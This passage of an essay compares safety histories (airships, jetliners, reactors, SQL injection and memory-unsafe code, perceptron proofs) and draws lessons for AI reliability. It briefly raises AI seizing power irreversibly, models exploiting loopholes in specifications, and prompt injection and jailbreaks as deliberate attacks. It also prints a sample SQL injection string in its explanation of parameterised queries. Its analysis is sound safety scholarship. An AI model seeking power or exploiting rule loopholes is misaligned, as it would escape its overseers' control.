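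The committee credited the skill of Hugo Eckener, the head of the Zeppelin company, and his colleagues in avoiding or surviving storms. The *Los Angeles*, which the Germans had built for the US Navy, provides some support for this. In June 1930 it faced weather much like the *Akron*'s, and its crew went out to sea, let the storm pass between them and the coast, and came home behind it. The ship flew until 1932, when the navy retired it to save money. Radar and satellites would later have made storms much easier to avoid. Better materials would also have helped, because buoyancy limits a hull's weight but not its strength per kilogram.

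Still, 590 flights are too few to establish that a form of transport is safe. If each flight had carried a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal accident, the *Graf Zeppelin* would have had about a 31 per cent chance of completing all of them without one. No modern airline could operate at that level of risk, even allowing for how long the flights were. Avoiding storms also limits what an airship can be used for. A captain who can wait for good weather is safer than one who has to scout for a fleet or keep to a timetable all year, and the British government had wanted R101 to provide a year-round service.

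### A record that stops early

The congressional committee knew that its evidence was incomplete. It argued that steamships, railways, cars and submarines had all killed many people during their development, and recommended that the navy build a replacement for the *Akron*. This argument would have been right about boilers. But the committee listed only technologies that people had kept, so its list could not show how often technologies with early disasters are abandoned. Twenty months later the *Macon* was lost too, and the navy gave up rigid airships.

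Safety was only one reason rigid airships were abandoned. Britain ended its programme in 1931, during the Depression, although the inquiry into the R101 crash had offered no opinion on the future of airships (Evening Post, *Report of Court of Inquiry*, 1931). The crash had killed many of the country's leading airship experts. A witness told Congress that only two or three people who knew anything about airships were left in England, which made it almost impossible to start again. The *Hindenburg* fire then ended airship passenger flights. Davison writes that the Second World War secured the market for aeroplanes by bringing larger aircraft and long paved runways, though aeroplanes were still much more dangerous than they are now.

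Because rigid airships were abandoned, they have only an early accident record. If Americans had given up high-pressure boilers in 1850, while explosions were still increasing, many historians would have called the danger inherent, and there would have been no later record to show they were wrong. Anyone who judges airships by their losses alone could be making the same mistake.

The argument from buoyancy is better evidence because it does not depend on how many ships crashed. It gives good reason to think that a large airship will always have little strength to spare in a violent storm. But it does not establish the residual accident rate. That would have depended on how often crews with good forecasts still met such storms, and nobody flew large airships for long enough to find out.

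## Jetliners and nuclear reactors

Yann LeCun compares AI to the airliner and predicts that AI's failures will turn out to be signs of immaturity. In an interview with TIME, he said it would have been stupid for engineers in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand passengers without testing it, and that AI developers won't treat superintelligence that way either. He thinks people who call AI unsafe are making the easy half of the argument, because it takes little skill to think of hundreds of ways a turbojet could blow up and a great deal to design one that doesn't. But he also said that engineers have not begun to solve the problem, because nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system.

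Aviation's record supports him on the main point. John Downer notes in *Book Review* that commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, and that the same rate today would mean over 7,000 fatal crashes a year. For 2025, Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights. Airbus left out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people that June because investigators had not yet settled its cause. Including it would make the rate about one fatal accident in nine million flights.

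Whether AI can become as safe as airliners depends on how airliners became so safe. Downer, a science and technology studies scholar at the University of Bristol, thinks the usual explanation is wrong.

### A billion hours between failures

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight hours between failures. Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) points out that one test system would have to run without failing for over 114,000 years to demonstrate this. A thousand copies tested in parallel would still need 114 years. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's commercial jets have flown 1,969 million hours since 1959, only about twice the required average between failures.

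Regulators use calculation to estimate failure rates too low to test directly. Engineers build in redundancy by fitting a second unit that can do the work if the first one fails. Suppose each unit has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, a rate that a laboratory can verify by testing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both units is 0.0001², or 0.00000001.

Now suppose that one in a hundred of each unit's failures has a cause that also disables its partner. The chance of losing both rises to about one in a million, a hundred times the calculated risk. If the same cause also disabled a third unit, adding that unit would lower the calculated risk to one in a trillion but leave the real risk near one in a million. To measure how often units fail together, engineers would have to test them together for long enough to see it happen, which returns them to the original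 problem.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several common-cause failures that nobody had allowed for. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines near Jakarta after flying through volcanic ash, and the crew restarted them only after the plane had glided out of the cloud. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up after a number in its guidance software grew too large. The guidance computer shut down and passed control to its backup, which was running the same software and shut down a few milliseconds later.

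Engineers also cannot be sure that a test resembles real service in every way that matters. To certify an engine, they run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They avoid thawed birds, which have lost moisture, but still argue about the right species, number and speed. For most machines such doubts are tolerable. They become serious as the reliability target rises, Downer explains in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, because moving from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000 means anticipating events that are ten times rarer.

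Airliners seem to meet the FAA's target, even though by this reasoning nobody should be able to predict that a new one will. Boeing's figures imply that the 737-600 to -900 family has made about 140 million flights, or about 280 million hours if its flights are of average length. If each aircraft had a hundred critical systems, and each system caused a crash once in a billion hours, the family would have had about 28 crashes. It has had 11 fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft, from all causes including bad weather and pilots' mistakes. This rough check cannot confirm the target for any single system, but it suggests that the regulators were not far too optimistic.

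### Design stability

Downer's explanation is that the regulators do not really depend on tests and calculations, even if their paperwork implies otherwise. A new airliner differs from earlier models only in limited ways, so in practice the FAA looks at how those models performed, satisfies itself that the changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new model will be about as reliable. An army similarly judges its rifles by how often they have jammed.

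This works because of what Downer calls design stability, a deep reluctance to change a design until others have thoroughly tried the change. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer passes on the pilot's commands electronically, both save weight and therefore fuel. Manufacturers still waited until military aircraft had used them for decades. Past flights are good evidence about a new aircraft only if it resembles the aircraft that flew them. Many lessons from accidents are also so specific that a design change would make them useless. An example is how metal fatigues around a particular arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air.

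Stability would achieve little without many flights to learn from and people determined to find out what went wrong. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, needed both. De Havilland had tested it well beyond what the rules required. It pressurised a prototype fuselage to twice the working pressure, and later put the same fuselage through a further 16,000 pressure cycles before it cracked at a window corner. The planned life was only 10,000 cycles. But in January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard.

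The airline stopped its Comet flights while engineers made modifications "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", as quoted in the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. They did not think of metal fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and 16 days later another Comet broke up near Naples after only 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

Investigators then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped up the pressure in its cabin. The cabin burst at a window corner after the equivalent of 3,060 flights. De Havilland's earlier test had used double pressure, which no Comet in service had undergone. According to the FAA, that test was misleading because the double pressure had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue.

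Downer, like many others, attributes the Comet losses to rectangular windows. The official inquiry's account is a little different. Salvage crews raised about 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft from the seabed, and the wreckage showed that the first fracture ran through two windows in the cabin roof that housed radio aerials. The court thought the fracture had most probably started at a bolt hole near a corner of the rear window, and gave the basic cause as too much stress around the windows and other openings. Rounder windows alone might not have been enough, since the later Comet 2 had them and its fuselage still cracked at the rivet holes under test, as the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* records. A minister told Parliament that the court could not positively explain the Naples crash because nobody could salvage the wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

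Sir Arnold Hall, who led the investigation, told the court that tests had found no inherent defect in the design and that the Comet needed only thicker skin and some strengthening, according to the newspaper report *“Slight” Changes Needed*. An aeroplane, unlike a rigid airship, could carry the extra metal. A redesigned Comet was carrying passengers four years later. Regulators wrote the lesson into their rules, as engineers had done with the boiler codes, and required fatigue tests to use a cabin that had not already been through strength tests. Engineers were still surprised by later fatigue failures. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the fuselage failure of an Aloha Airlines jet in 1988 to argue that some accidents are unforeseeable.

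### Concorde and the limits of stability

Concorde departed further from established designs than any other Western airliner. It cruised at over twice the speed of other jets, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that lowered so the pilots could see when landing. Its one fatal crash, in Paris in July 2000, killed 113 people by The Independent's count. Downer estimates that Concordes made about 50,000 flights, which gives a rate of 20 fatal accidents per million flights. He concludes that regulators should never have approved the aircraft.

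A single crash is weak evidence for an accident rate. AirSafe Journal gives Concorde's rate as 12.5 fatal events per million flights, which implies 80,000 flights, not 50,000. Still, an aircraft with a true rate of one fatal accident per million flights would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of a fatal accident in 50,000 flights, so Concorde was probably much more dangerous than the ordinary jets of its day. It had flown for 24 years without a fatal accident before the crash, but it had made too few flights for that record to reveal the danger.

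Airbus's figures complicate the case for keeping designs stable. Over ten years, the newest generation of jets, which have fly-by-wire controls, averaged 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, against 0.14 for the generation before. Over their whole histories, the newest jets have had 91 per cent fewer fatal accidents in which pilots lost control in flight. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft make 79 per cent of the newest generation's flights, and newer aircraft may also have gone to better airlines. But at least some of the gain probably came from the technology. Downer's argument still holds if it means that designs should change slowly and one thing at a time. The first of these jets entered service in 1988, and 37 years later they still made only 59 per cent of flights.

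There is also no precise way to say when a design has stayed the same. Regulators examine a new design much more closely than a light modification of an old one, but Downer observes that they could never fully define a light modification. The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. By Boeing's figures, it has had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the family it succeeded. The higher rate is based on two crashes, so chance could explain the difference. Downer's stronger evidence is that the crashes came from avoidable design flaws. A panel blew off another 737 MAX in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out bolts, and Downer took this as a sign that Boeing was losing the culture that had made its aircraft safe.

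### Why reactors are harder to know

Downer describes a forum on nuclear energy and climate change where a manager in Chinese infrastructure argued that engineers can build safe reactors because they can build safe jetliners. Regulators assess both with the same combination of tests and redundancy calculations. But reactors lack the service record that, for jetliners, makes up for the weakness of those methods. In 2011 there were about 400 commercial reactors. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run since the start of the nuclear age without an accident, their combined hours would be about a tenth of those needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators demand.

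Reactors also differ from one another much more than jetliners do. There are several basic types, each with its own generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local risks such as earthquakes and floods. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs had little bearing on other plants. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, accident-free years at one plant are not evidence about the safety of another.

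The experts had a good point about Chernobyl. A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing more neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In the most common types, ordinary water is both the moderator and the coolant, so if it boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the reaction dies down. The Chernobyl type used graphite as the moderator and water only as the coolant. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons. When it turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, but the graphite kept slowing them, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. This effect could outweigh everything that held the reaction back when the reactor was at low power, as it was on the night of the accident in 1986.

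This instability was specific to one reactor design, and operators later reduced it in the surviving reactors of that type by changing the fuel and adding material that absorbs neutrons. Every fission power reactor has another hazard. After the chain reaction stops, the radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, and the fuel will melt unless something carries that heat away. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down properly after an earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled the backup generators that should have powered the cooling. The safety assessment had wrongly assumed that the generators would fail independently. Fission makes the heat unavoidable, but the generators could have been placed where one wave would not reach them all.

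Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, depending partly on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three. With 400 reactors, that is one every three to nine years, much more often than official assessments predicted. That is still far too few for the nuclear industry to learn from meltdowns as aviation learned from crashes, and nobody would want more. The two Comet crashes off Italy that taught aviation a lesson killed 56 people, whereas a single meltdown can empty a whole region for years.

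Supporters of nuclear power judge it by deaths per unit of electricity. Even with Chernobyl included, that figure is far lower than for coal, whose smoke kills people every day without any accident. Reactors can also melt down without killing many people, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, where the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. This is a strong argument that nuclear power has been worth having, and Downer's argument does not refute it, since he is concerned with accidents that have not happened yet. The record of some 400 reactors over a few decades is enough to estimate roughly how often meltdowns occur, but not to confirm that a much worse one is as unlikely as calculated.

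### Which of aviation's conditions AI meets

AI has plenty of service experience, because people use language models on an enormous scale and users and testers keep reporting failures. AI investigators also have an advantage over those in aviation, because they can often rerun the same model on the same input as many times as they like, whereas Hall's team had to wait for trawlers to bring up pieces of the Comet.

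AI does much worse on design stability. Developers replace their models within months, and training a new one sets its parameters afresh, so a good record for the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Language models have used much the same architecture and training methods for years, though, and lessons about those carry over. But what developers learn about one model's quirks may not apply to the next, and aviation built its safety on that kind of detail.

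Learning from accidents is also harder. Investigators traced a Comet disaster to the edge of a bolt hole, but developers can seldom trace a model's mistake to anything so definite. They can train the model on the cases it got wrong without finding out why it got them wrong. Similarly, engineers modified the Comet after the Elba crash without knowing what had caused it, and believed they had dealt with the problem.

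LeCun's comparison has another gap, because Airbus's accident figures exclude sabotage, terrorism and military action. They therefore measure how safe airliners are against weather, wear and honest mistakes. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are deliberate attacks, so the figures provide little evidence about whether refinement can defeat them.

### What high-reliability engineering can lend

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* he lists what such work requires. Engineers must know exactly what the device should do and what conditions it will meet, and understand it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. Their tests must produce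 many measurements to compare with the predictions, not just a pass or a fail, because any mismatch exposes something the engineers had missed. The part for the solar probe worked on its first real trial, which had to be in space.

Byrnes thinks almost none of this can apply yet to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. Nobody in 1994 could have specified the decisions Jeff Bezos would make at Amazon, since the cloud computing business he later built did not exist even as an idea. An AGI would be valuable because it too could make decisions that nobody could specify in advance. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had proposed hundreds of pages specifying acceptable behaviour. Byrnes replies that a capable AI held to the letter of such rules will find loopholes, and that if it can reliably follow their spirit,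 one line telling it not to do bad things would be enough.

Byrnes nevertheless considers the methods indispensable. AGIs will have to behave well the first time they have the chance to seize power irreversibly, and he knows of no other way to get a new system right on the first attempt. Developers would presumably have to specify the AI's motives instead of its actions, and he says he does not know how. LeCun would answer that engineers will test as they go. Byrnes objects that no safe test resembles a world in which millions of such systems act freely, and that approaching that world gradually does not remove the difference. He distinguishes reliability from robustness with the example of a car that works 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry track but hardly at all in freezing rain.

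His objection is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm. Most failures of current models leave developers a chance to try again, so the aviation method is more useful there. One reader who replied to Byrnes argued for pursuing very high reliability on narrow tasks first, and AI companies already write long specifications for how their models should behave. Another suggested that if 99.9 per cent of a large population of AIs behaved well, the remaining problem would be to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. This is von Neumann's argument for redundancy, which again holds only if the failures are independent. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so an input that misleads one of them will often mislead them all, as happened with the twin computers on Ariane 5.

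Even all of Byrnes's methods together would not make a system as reliable as an airliner. A solar probe has to work once, and a 1 per cent chance of failure might be acceptable. If Downer is right, understanding and tests cannot achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours without a long record of service, and a first attempt has no such record.

### Safe by design

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, draw a different lesson from reactors. In their account, the first designers cared mainly about getting energy from fission at all, then added safety devices to compensate for the weaknesses of their designs. Engineers learned from Chernobyl that such devices can fail in exceptional circumstances, and research turned to reactors that are safe by design. Aydin and colleagues compare today's language models to the early reactors because safety training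 comes last and is easy to undo.

They propose to put the values into the training text from the beginning. Existing models would rewrite the training material as the experiences of a single narrator, who reads books, talks with teachers and relatives, and moves from simple subjects to difficult ones. For example, a passage on forestry might become a lesson from a kind grandfather who also talks about caring for the land. They hope that knowledge and values learned together will be hard to separate. The Wright brothers worked in a similar order. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* recounts that they spent years learning to control gliders before adding a motor, while rivals who put power first crashed.

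The reactor history is more complicated than Aydin and colleagues suggest. Water-moderated reactors, which lack Chernobyl's instability, were in use decades before 1986, so the flaw came from a choice among available designs and was not a stage that all early reactors went through. Their safety in this respect also follows from known physics, since without water the neutrons stay fast. Nobody knows of a comparable law that would make values learned early survive later training. The proposal is a hypothesis that its supporters would have to test by trying to remove the values.

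Downer's work also makes a drawback clear. A model raised in this way would start, like Concorde, with little relevant service experience, and many of the lessons from older models might not apply. Developers could gain that experience by using small models for work where mistakes do little harm, much as airlines waited to adopt fly-by-wire until the military had flown it for decades.

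## SQL injection and memory errors in software

Software, far more than boilers or airliners, has to withstand people who deliberately look for its weak points. Attackers kept exploiting two of its worst flaws, SQL injection and memory errors, through decades of patching. These flaws became rare only where programmers changed how they wrote code.

### How text turns into instructions

Most websites keep their customers, orders and passwords in a database, and request records from it in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by the name a visitor types in. The simplest way to write the request, or query, is to join pieces of text:

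`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"`

If the visitor types Smith, the database receives `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'` and returns Smith's orders. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. But visitors can type quotation marks too. A customer called O'Brien gets an error message, because the apostrophe ends the name early. Someone who types `x' OR 'a'='a` gets much more:

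`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every record, and the database returns everybody's orders. This is an SQL injection, in which text supplied as data becomes part of the instructions. In bad cases, an attacker can copy or alter the whole database.

One repair is to clean up the input, for example by doubling every apostrophe so that the database treats it as part of the name. This works wherever programmers remember to do it correctly, but a large website builds queries in many places, and an attacker needs only one that somebody missed.

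A parameterised query makes cleaning the input unnecessary. The program sends the query with a placeholder, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`, and supplies the name separately. The database works out the structure of the query without the name, then only compares the name with those on record. If a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for orders from a customer with that name and finds none. Nothing typed into the name field can change the structure of the query, however ingenious the attacker is.

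### From 1998 to the peak and after

The first public account of SQL injection was probably an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998, according to eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009). Jeff Forristal wrote it under the name "rain forest puppy". In eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered*, he recalls that few websites used full SQL databases at the time. He later used the flaw to gain administrator access to the discussion forum of the security site PacketStorm, along with some 800 of the forum's passwords. In *How I hacked PacketStorm*, he wrote that programmers already knew to avoid certain dangerous functions, but many did not know that anyone could tamper with a query.

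Criminals took about ten years to exploit the flaw widely. An IBM researcher told eWeek in 2009 that criminals had learned how to do so only in the past year or year and a half. According to the Pwnie Awards, prizes given by security researchers, a wave of automated attacks reportedly compromised more than half a million websites in one year. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, dates the peak of SQL injection attacks to around 2010. By then many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. After a decade of breaches, programming tools had safer defaults, and SQL injection is now rare in websites.

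The remedy was therefore known for most of the time the problem was getting worse. In December 2020, Secure Code Warrior's *Happy Birthday SQL Injection* still called the flaw "the bug that can't be squashed", and cited a breach that August that had exposed the accounts of 8.3 million users of the image site Freepik. Secure Code Warrior sells security training to programmers, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

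SQL injection still occurs in old code because a parameterised query protects only the code that uses it. A page written in 2005 that builds its queries by joining strings may work well for its owners, who then have no reason to change it. Placeholders can also stand only for values, not column names, so programmers who want to let visitors choose which column to sort by may go back to joining strings.

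*Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024) reports that too many unsafe constructs remained in Google's code when the safe ones were optional, so Google's tools now reject unsafe constructs unless an expert has approved an exception. The paper's figures are for cross-site scripting, a related flaw in which an attacker's text runs as code in another person's browser. Before 2012, Google products such as Gmail often had a few dozen of these flaws a year. After the change the number dropped to nearly zero, and Google Photos, built with the safe tools from the start, has never had a reported case. Kern, a Google engineer, told the OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, that the root cause was an interface that relied on developers to use it safely.

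### Reading and writing outside the lines

Memory errors are much older than SQL injection. Rebert and Kern trace the first report of them to 1972. These errors occur mainly in C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and web browsers.

A C program might set aside memory for ten numbers, in positions 0 to 9. If the program later stores something in position 12, C does not normally check that the position exists, so the program writes over whatever is there. That might be another customer's data or the address of the code it will run next. An attacker who can choose what gets written there may be able to take over the program. Similarly, reading past the end can reveal passwords and other secrets.

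The other common error, called "use after free", is one of timing. One part of a program releases memory it has finished with but keeps the address. Another part then stores other data there, and the first part reads or alters that data by mistake.

C programs access memory constantly, and each access is safe only if certain conditions hold in every state the program can reach. If a large program has a million risky operations and its programmers get 99.99 per cent of them right, a hundred errors remain. In an example from Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019), a browser correctly checked a position in a piece of text, but a later step could change the text's length before the browser wrote to it. Moving the check fixed the problem, but a seemingly harmless reorganisation of the code could have brought it back.

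Microsoft reported that memory errors caused about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed and catalogued each year, and that this share had barely changed in more than a decade of code review, training and automated analysis. Rebert and Kern give the same figure for serious vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser, and 68 per cent for flaws that attackers were exploiting before a fix existed. The steady share at Microsoft shows that memory errors persisted despite these efforts, though they may have become rarer, since the share would also stay steady if every kind of flaw declined at the same rate.

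Software companies first responded to memory errors by patching them. They then added mitigations, which make the errors harder to exploit but slow programs down, and attackers regularly get around them. Next came automated testing, mainly fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program enormous numbers of odd inputs to find failures. According to Google (2024), its free fuzzing service helped people find and fix over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects. Yet in 2023 attackers were exploiting a memory error in the code that decodes WebP images, and fuzzing had missed it despite exercising 97.55 per cent of the relevant file.

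### Android changes its new code

The rules of a memory-safe language prevent these errors. Java, for instance, checks every position before using it and reclaims memory only when nothing in the program still refers to it. This work takes time, which is why operating system developers stayed with C and C++. Rust, a newer language, does most of its checking before the program runs. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might use memory after giving it back.

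Around 2019 Android's developers began writing more of their new code in Java, Kotlin and later Rust, and mostly left the old code alone. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) counts 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022. According to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), the number rose slightly in 2023, then fell to 27 in the first nine months of 2024, which Google projected to 36 for the full year. Memory errors fell from 76 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 36 per cent in 2022 and 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20 per cent for the first time.

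The counts are better evidence than the shares, because the share of memory errors also falls when other flaws increase. Other flaws did increase at first. Android's total stayed at around 20 vulnerabilities a month until 2022, and Google's percentages imply that the other kinds roughly doubled, from about 70 a year to about 150. Google also warned that the correlation does not prove cause, since it had improved its testing and its handling of memory over the same years, but it added that other projects with the same improvements had seen no such shift.

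People gradually find and fix vulnerabilities, so most are in new or recently changed code. This is why the total could fall so far while most of Android was still in unsafe languages. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the fraction left after *t* years is about *e*^(−*t*/λ). Google's simulation uses a λ of 2.5 years, which makes five-year-old code about 7.4 times safer than new code. With the longer lifetimes from a study of open-source software, it is 3.4 times safer.

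Suppose programmers add *f* new flaws a year. The number of flaws present, *N*, changes at the rate *f* − *N*/λ, so it settles at *f*λ. With 100 new flaws a year and λ at 2.5, the number settles at 250. Faster patching shortens λ and lowers this number, but some flaws will remain as long as programmers keep adding more. If new code adds only 10 flaws a year, the number falls towards 25 even if nobody rewrites the old code. Patching is still necessary because it removes the old flaws. The estimates of λ depend on which flaws people have found, and better search tools could find many more in old code.

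Rust itself has done even better than the Android totals suggest. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, and engineers caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single case, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if the true rate were five times higher, Rust would have about a thousandth as many memory vulnerabilities per line as C and C++.

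### What the change costs, and what it leaves

Rewriting old code is the largest expense. Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++, and Rebert and Kern thought that replacing it all would probably remain impractical. They also saw no realistic way to make C++ fully memory-safe. According to Cybersecurity Dive, US agencies found that more than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages. AI may reduce the cost of rewriting. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust, though rewriting one image library is a small job compared with rewriting an operating system.

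Rust, the safer language, seems to have saved work on new code. Vander Stoep found that Android's developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and spent about 25 per cent less time reviewing Rust. Mitigations and extra testing had always slowed development or made the finished software less efficient, so Rust removed a reason for putting safety off.

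Rust does not prevent all memory errors. An operating system has to control hardware and call older C code, and the compiler cannot verify either. Programmers put such code in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, and are responsible for its safety. The rest of the program is safe only if these blocks are correct. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI scanning system to find several memory errors in the library that comes with Rust. Some of them could affect programs that contained no unsafe blocks. However, reviewers know to look for such errors in the unsafe blocks, and one correction to the library protects every program rebuilt with it.

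Other vulnerabilities remain in any language. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who forgets to restrict an administrators' page to administrators. In an audit of Rust software discussed by the programming site corrode, the largest group of bugs came from checking a file and then acting on it in a separate step, which gives an attacker time to swap the file. Because of these bugs, the 2026 version of the Ubuntu operating system kept the older tools for copying, moving and deleting files.

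Many of the remaining flaws are less dangerous. In 2022, memory errors made up only 36 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities but 86 per cent of the critical ones. Google still fixed 216 Android flaws, 23 of them critical, in its monthly update in November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw* (2026). A phone with fewer memory errors can still have many other flaws, and because the total is not limited to memory errors, it does not show that they are becoming more common again.

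### Repair at the wrong level

Microsoft's figures in 2019 showed that decades of skilled effort had failed to get rid of memory errors. Nearly all of that effort went into repairing individual errors, or limiting their effects, in programs that were still in C and C++. This record was good evidence that large programs in those languages will always have memory errors, but poor evidence about software in general, because programs in Java already had very few. On Google's servers, where much of the code is in safer languages, memory errors caused only 16 to 29 per cent of vulnerabilities.

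A narrower claim, that fast, low-level software could not avoid the risk of memory errors, would have been harder to refute. It was reasonable to suspect this before Rust, because no widely used language offered both memory safety and the speed and control of C. The narrower claim was wrong too, but only the invention of a suitable language could show that. There was less reason to think SQL injection was unavoidable, since programmers could use parameterised queries with the same databases and give up almost nothing useful.

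Both design changes worked because someone could define the mistake precisely enough for a machine to rule it out. A database can keep data such as a name separate from a query, though David C argues that language models do not allow this separation. A compiler can reject code that might use memory after freeing it. But a compiler can't detect that a page should have been restricted to administrators unless a programmer has specified it, so that mistake is still common in every language.

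## What was proved about perceptrons and about hallucination

Decades of failed repairs made memory errors look unavoidable, until a new programming language avoided them. An *impossibility proof* shows that no system meeting stated assumptions can have a certain property. Unlike a conclusion drawn from past failures, a correct proof can't be overturned by a later invention, but it covers only systems that meet its assumptions. People have drawn much wider conclusions from correct proofs about the perceptron, an early neural network, and about *hallucination*, in which a language model states a plausible falsehood as fact.

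### One threshold unit and exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. Its final decision comes from a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *θ* and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, each either 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake.

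Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A threshold unit that computed it would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *θ*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *θ*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*, which contradicts the fourth condition. The right weights therefore don't exist, and training cannot find them.

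Exclusive-or was not much of an obstacle to Rosenblatt's machine, although popular accounts often stop there. The machine had a layer of "association units" between its light sensors and the threshold unit. One association unit that fires only when both inputs are on is enough, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ exceeds ½ exactly when one input is on and the other is off. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked the harder question of how much of a picture each association unit would need as input.

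One of their examples was parity, or whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd. They proved that if the picture has *n* positions for dots, at least one association unit must see all *n*. Suppose no unit sees more than *k*. Moving the dots around does not change the parity, so the machine's total, averaged over every rearrangement, is still on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on the number of black dots, *m*, and is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. It must cross the threshold at each of the *n* steps as *m* rises from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*. Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed *k* is enough to tell whether a figure is connected in pictures of every size.

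### A conjecture beside the theorems

These proofs apply to machines with a single layer of trained weights, and adding layers can overcome the limits they establish. If each exclusive-or combines two results from the level below, 20 levels can compute the parity of about a million dots. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units could compute any logical function. But nobody had a good way to train the inner layers, because nobody could tell from a wrong output which inner weights had caused it.

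Minsky and Papert's intuition was that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Researchers in the 1980s showed that the intuition was wrong, although the theorems of 1969 still hold. They popularised backpropagation, a method that replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight changes the error slightly. A computer can then work out how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error and adjust them all. Developers train today's language models, which have many layers, in the same way.

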